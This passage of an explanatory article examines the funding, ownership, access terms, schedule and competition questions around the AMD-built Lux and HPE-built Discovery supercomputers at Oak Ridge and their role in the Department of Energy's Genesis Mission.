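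Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further than either of them. In October 2025 he said he hoped for practical routes to fusion power within two to three years, and for most cancers to become manageable conditions within five to eight. Su gave no such dates for her examples at CES, so it would be unfair to judge her by his timelines.

Wright's deadline for fusion is 2027 or 2028, so it hasn't passed. No fusion plant supplies electricity yet, though a "practical route" could mean no more than a convincing design. Simulation can rule out bad designs cheaply, but engineers still have to build a reactor and find out how long its materials last. The deadline for the cancer forecast is between 2030 and 2033, and doctors can already control some cancers for many years. Regulators sometimes approve a new drug on early signs such as shrinking tumours, but doctors need at least five years to learn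 whether it keeps patients alive that long.

Mathematics has no such wait, because a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it down. Some of the most prominent AI discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics, including OpenAI's proofs, and they came from company models. They support Su's view that AI can speed up discovery, but they give a government little reason to build its own supercomputer for mathematics when it could pay for access to a company's model. The case for public machines is stronger for simulation, secret work, and large open datasets like the one ElMerFold produced, which no company has much reason to give away.

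## What is public and what is private in the Lux and Discovery partnership?

When AMD and the Department of Energy announced Lux and Discovery on 27 October 2025, Su said the two machines demonstrated "the power of public-private partnership at their best", according to AMD (2025). At CES the following January, she called the Genesis Mission the most ambitious public-private technology initiative in decades and said much of today's technology came from such partnerships. She also discussed partnerships in her Senate testimony, but in the context of making chips in the United States.

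History partly supports her. The American government paid for the early internet and for GPS, and companies later built industries on them. But public money came first, and companies mostly worked as contractors. People in the industry also call that arrangement a "partnership". In a statement published by the Department of Energy, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, says his company's "public-private partnership" began with Frontier, which the government bought. With Lux, by contrast, AMD has put in its own money, and half of the machine's time is for sale.

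Su's wording also varied on the day of the announcement, and the version in the release from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) fits the terms of the partnership better. There she called only Lux "a great example of public-private partnership at its best", and presented Discovery as the next step in AMD's long work for the Department of Energy.

### The Genesis Mission

The partnership now serves the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025), four weeks after the AMD announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a plan to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single "closed-loop" platform for experiments. In a closed loop, an AI model proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one.

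All 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, according to ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025) traces the idea to a strategy for linking research computers that the department proposed in 2020 and the Biden administration continued.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first 278 research projects for its Genesis Mission. National laboratories lead 87 of them and universities lead 168, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put the funding at $5 billion, five times the combined figure for Lux and Discovery.

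Oak Ridge National Laboratory's web page about Lux now uses "SI", short for superintelligence, in most places where one would expect "AI". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that told federal departments to replace the older term. Legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An earlier copy of the Lux page has "AI" in the same sentences, so "SI training" on Lux is ordinary AI training.

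### One announcement, two arrangements

AMD describes the $1 billion as combined private and public funding, but doesn't say how the sum is split between the two machines or between AMD and the government.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright distinguished the two deals in his statement, calling Lux "the first example of a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" and Discovery "part of a competitive procurement process". In a competitive procurement, the department sets out what it needs, companies bid, and the government pays the winner to deliver. Electronics360 describes Discovery as following this older model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says AMD is "co-investing" with the department in Lux.

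In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, a department official described a new approach in which the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. The official applied this description to both Lux and Discovery, but it is hard to reconcile with a competitive purchase of Discovery.

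| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| How the deal came about | Partnership with AMD | Competitive procurement |
| Lead company | AMD, with Oracle and HPE | HPE, with AMD |
| Who pays | AMD and the department, shares undisclosed | Probably the department, price undisclosed |
| Host | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge |
| Operator | Oak Ridge, for the department | Oak Ridge, presumably on the same basis |
| Owner | Not stated | Not stated, but normally the government |
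| Use | Half Genesis Mission, half paid | Terms not announced |

Reuters' account suggests that companies supplied much of the hardware for Lux, yet Oak Ridge counts the machine as part of the department's computing infrastructure. Ownership matters because the owner will probably decide whether to upgrade, move or sell the GPUs when the agreement ends. Oak Ridge gives no end date, though it offers paid projects of up to five years.

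Discovery probably accounts for most of the $1 billion. If it cost $600 million, as El Capitan did, the remaining $400 million would come to about $99,000 for each GPU in Lux, several times the usual price of such chips before any volume discount. Networking, cooling and electricity would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If this is right, most of the money is for a conventional purchase rather than the new kind of partnership.

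AMD calls Lux the country's first "AI factory" for science, meaning a machine built mainly to train, adapt and run AI models. It also says both computers will support "sovereign AI", which is AI that a country trains and runs on computers under its own control. That control applies to the finished machines, not to all of their manufacturing. AMD designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan.

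### Who gets to use Lux?

Oak Ridge puts Lux's capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, or 28 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node. The machine has 504 nodes, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026), and running them all continuously would give about 4.4 million node-hours a year. Oak Ridge's figure is about 79% of that maximum, which leaves room for maintenance, idle time and nodes that run permanent services.

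Half the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. Oak Ridge reserves the other half for paid use by companies and public bodies, and AMD does its own development and testing in that half.

| | Node-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, per year | 1,750,000 | 14 million |
| Paid use and AMD, per year | 1,750,000 | 14 million |
| Smallest purchase, for six months | 175,000 | 1.4 million |

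The smallest purchase, 175,000 node-hours, is enough to run about 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs, continuously for six months (about 4,380 hours). A customer can also use the time in bursts, for instance by running 400 nodes for 18 days.

The paid half comes to 875,000 node-hours every six months. That is enough for five customers each buying the minimum, but only if AMD uses none of it. Oak Ridge gives no figure for AMD's own use and does not explain whether AMD pays for its time or receives it in return for its investment.

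Customers pay the department's standard rate for proprietary work, but the Lux page doesn't state that rate. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, the minimum purchase would cost $2.8 million. A start-up with investors might be able to afford that, but few university groups could.

The laboratory says no other system offers large-scale access to GPUs without a long-term commitment. That description is generous, because the service has a six-month minimum and cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour. But it is harder to rent thousands of connected GPUs for a couple of weeks, which Lux's customers can do.

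Arena Physica, a private company, said on 12 November 2026 that it planned to train its next model on Lux with AMD. Its current model, Heaviside-1, is a surrogate that predicts the electromagnetic field around a device such as an antenna. According to EconoTimes, it was trained on 250,000 simulations, and its overall error near the device was about 19% for families of shapes in the training data and 33% for families outside it. Training on a wider range of shapes could narrow that gap, so the project is a sensible use of a machine like Lux. It is also commercial work, aimed at products such as 6G antennas and car sensors. Arena hasn't said whether it will buy time on Lux or use some of AMD's.

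### Lux's delay and Discovery's schedule

In October 2025 AMD promised Lux for early 2026. Reuters reported that it would come online within six months, by late April, and that Su called it the fastest deployment of a computer this size she had seen. But in July 2026 AMD still described Lux as under construction and expected funded projects to start in October. StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) carried the same text on 28 July. Lux entered the TOP500 on 16 November, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

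AMD did not explain the delay in its July text. Lux still took less than 13 months from announcement to ranking, whereas Frontier took three years, from May 2019 to May 2022. The comparison favors Lux because AMD was already selling the chips Lux uses, while Frontier had to wait for new ones. Private companies can move much faster. Lux has about 4,000 GPUs, while Elon Musk's xAI said it installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis in 122 days in 2024.

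HPE should deliver Discovery, the later of the two machines, in 2028, and users should get access in 2029. It will have AMD's next generation of EPYC processors, code-named Venice, and MI430X GPUs in HPE's new GX5000 cabinets. AMD promises "full native FP64", meaning that the GPUs have circuits for double-precision arithmetic and don't have to emulate it with many low-precision operations. At 288 teraflops per GPU and Lux's Linpack efficiency of about 70%, roughly 6,700 GPUs would match Frontier's Linpack score. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters he expected enormous gains but couldn't predict how large they would be.

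The design also puts more emphasis on moving data, both between a chip and its memory and between nodes, which AMD calls "Bandwidth Everywhere". For many simulations, bandwidth could matter more than the headline speed, as El Capitan's low HPCG score suggests.

Oak Ridge wants to use Discovery for simulation and AI together. Its examples include AI models for safer and cheaper nuclear power, digital twins of patients, and aircraft design that takes months instead of years. The Department of Energy goes further in its release, promising "discovery cycles" of weeks instead of years, which is believable only for work done mostly on computers.

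### What the public gets

The best argument for the Lux model is speed, because a normal procurement can take longer than an AI chip stays current. A government that always waited three or four years would keep training its models on old hardware, unless it ordered chips before they existed, as the US did with Frontier.

Lux is also more useful at a national laboratory than it would be in an ordinary data centre. It shares a file system with Frontier, so a team with time on both can run simulations on Frontier and train a surrogate model on Lux without moving the results. Its security rules allow work on export-controlled data. Streiffer argued that the laboratories suit this kind of partnership because they look after data of national importance and know how to run large machines.

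Whether the cost-sharing is a good deal depends on numbers the partners haven't given. Suppose Lux costs $200 million over its life, including electricity and staff (an invented figure). If AMD contributes $100 million, the public pays half the cost and gets half the time, which seems fair. If AMD contributes $40 million, the public pays $160 million for the same half, and AMD gets a cheap place to test its products. Income from paying customers could make up the difference, but only if it goes to the department. AMD also benefits from seeing how real scientific programs run on its chips, and from having a famous laboratory to show to other customers. The government has no reason to object to these benefits, but they are a reason to ask AMD for a larger contribution.

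### Competition and AMD's interest in policy

Wright's contrast with Discovery implies that Lux didn't go through the same competition. Without rival bids, outsiders can't easily judge whether another company would have offered more computing, or a larger public share, for the same money. AMD can reply that it and HPE won Discovery in an open contest, and that the department makes similar deals with AMD's competitors.

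The clearest example is at Argonne National Laboratory, where the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines the day after the AMD announcement. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. Solstice, with about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux, would also use the new public-private model, with investment from industry. So the department isn't favouring AMD over Nvidia, but giving each large supplier its own laboratory doesn't make them compete on price.

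More such deals are likely. The official who spoke to Reuters called the AMD machines the first of many. That month the department asked companies for proposals to build AI data centres and power plants at Oak Ridge, according to FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge*.

Early deals can also shape later ones. AMD says programs written for Frontier will move to Discovery easily, which is good for scientists but gives AMD an advantage the next time Oak Ridge buys a supercomputer. AMD answers that its software is open source. This helps because programmers can adapt much of the code for other chips, though they still have to retune it.

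AMD's interest in government policy raises a different concern. AMD supplied Lux and also lobbies for more public spending on computing. Its head of government relations wrote *The Genesis Mission* (2026), which praises the programme. The government also decides which chips AMD may export. In August 2025 AMD agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. There is no evidence that Lux influenced any of these decisions. Large suppliers always have a stake in policy, and Su is open about hers. But the usual protection against favouritism is to publish the terms of a deal, and the most important terms of this deal have not been published.

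AMD also helps show whether the programme works. In July it invited Genesis teams to bring it their models and data, and offered to help them "build repeatable success stories". Its engineers know the chips best, so their help is valuable. But a comparison by someone outside AMD would be more convincing. They could, for example, run the same task on Lux, Frontier and rented cloud computers, and publish the cost of each.

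### Selling time on a public machine

The department has long let companies do private research at its facilities, including its X-ray sources, if they cover the cost. Researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing. Lux gives an unusually large share to private work, which normally takes up a small part of a facility's time. AMD could argue in its defence that without its money, Lux might have been smaller or arrived later, and the public half might not exist.

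That defence is weaker if public researchers run short of computing time. If all 278 of the first Genesis projects used Lux equally, each would get about 6,300 node-hours a year, equivalent to the whole machine for half a day. The smallest paying customer buys nearly 28 times that many node-hours to use over six months. Many Genesis projects won't need Lux, and some will use other machines, so the real shares will be larger. It will be easier to judge whether an even split was right once it is known how long the funded teams have to wait and how much of the paid half AMD uses itself.
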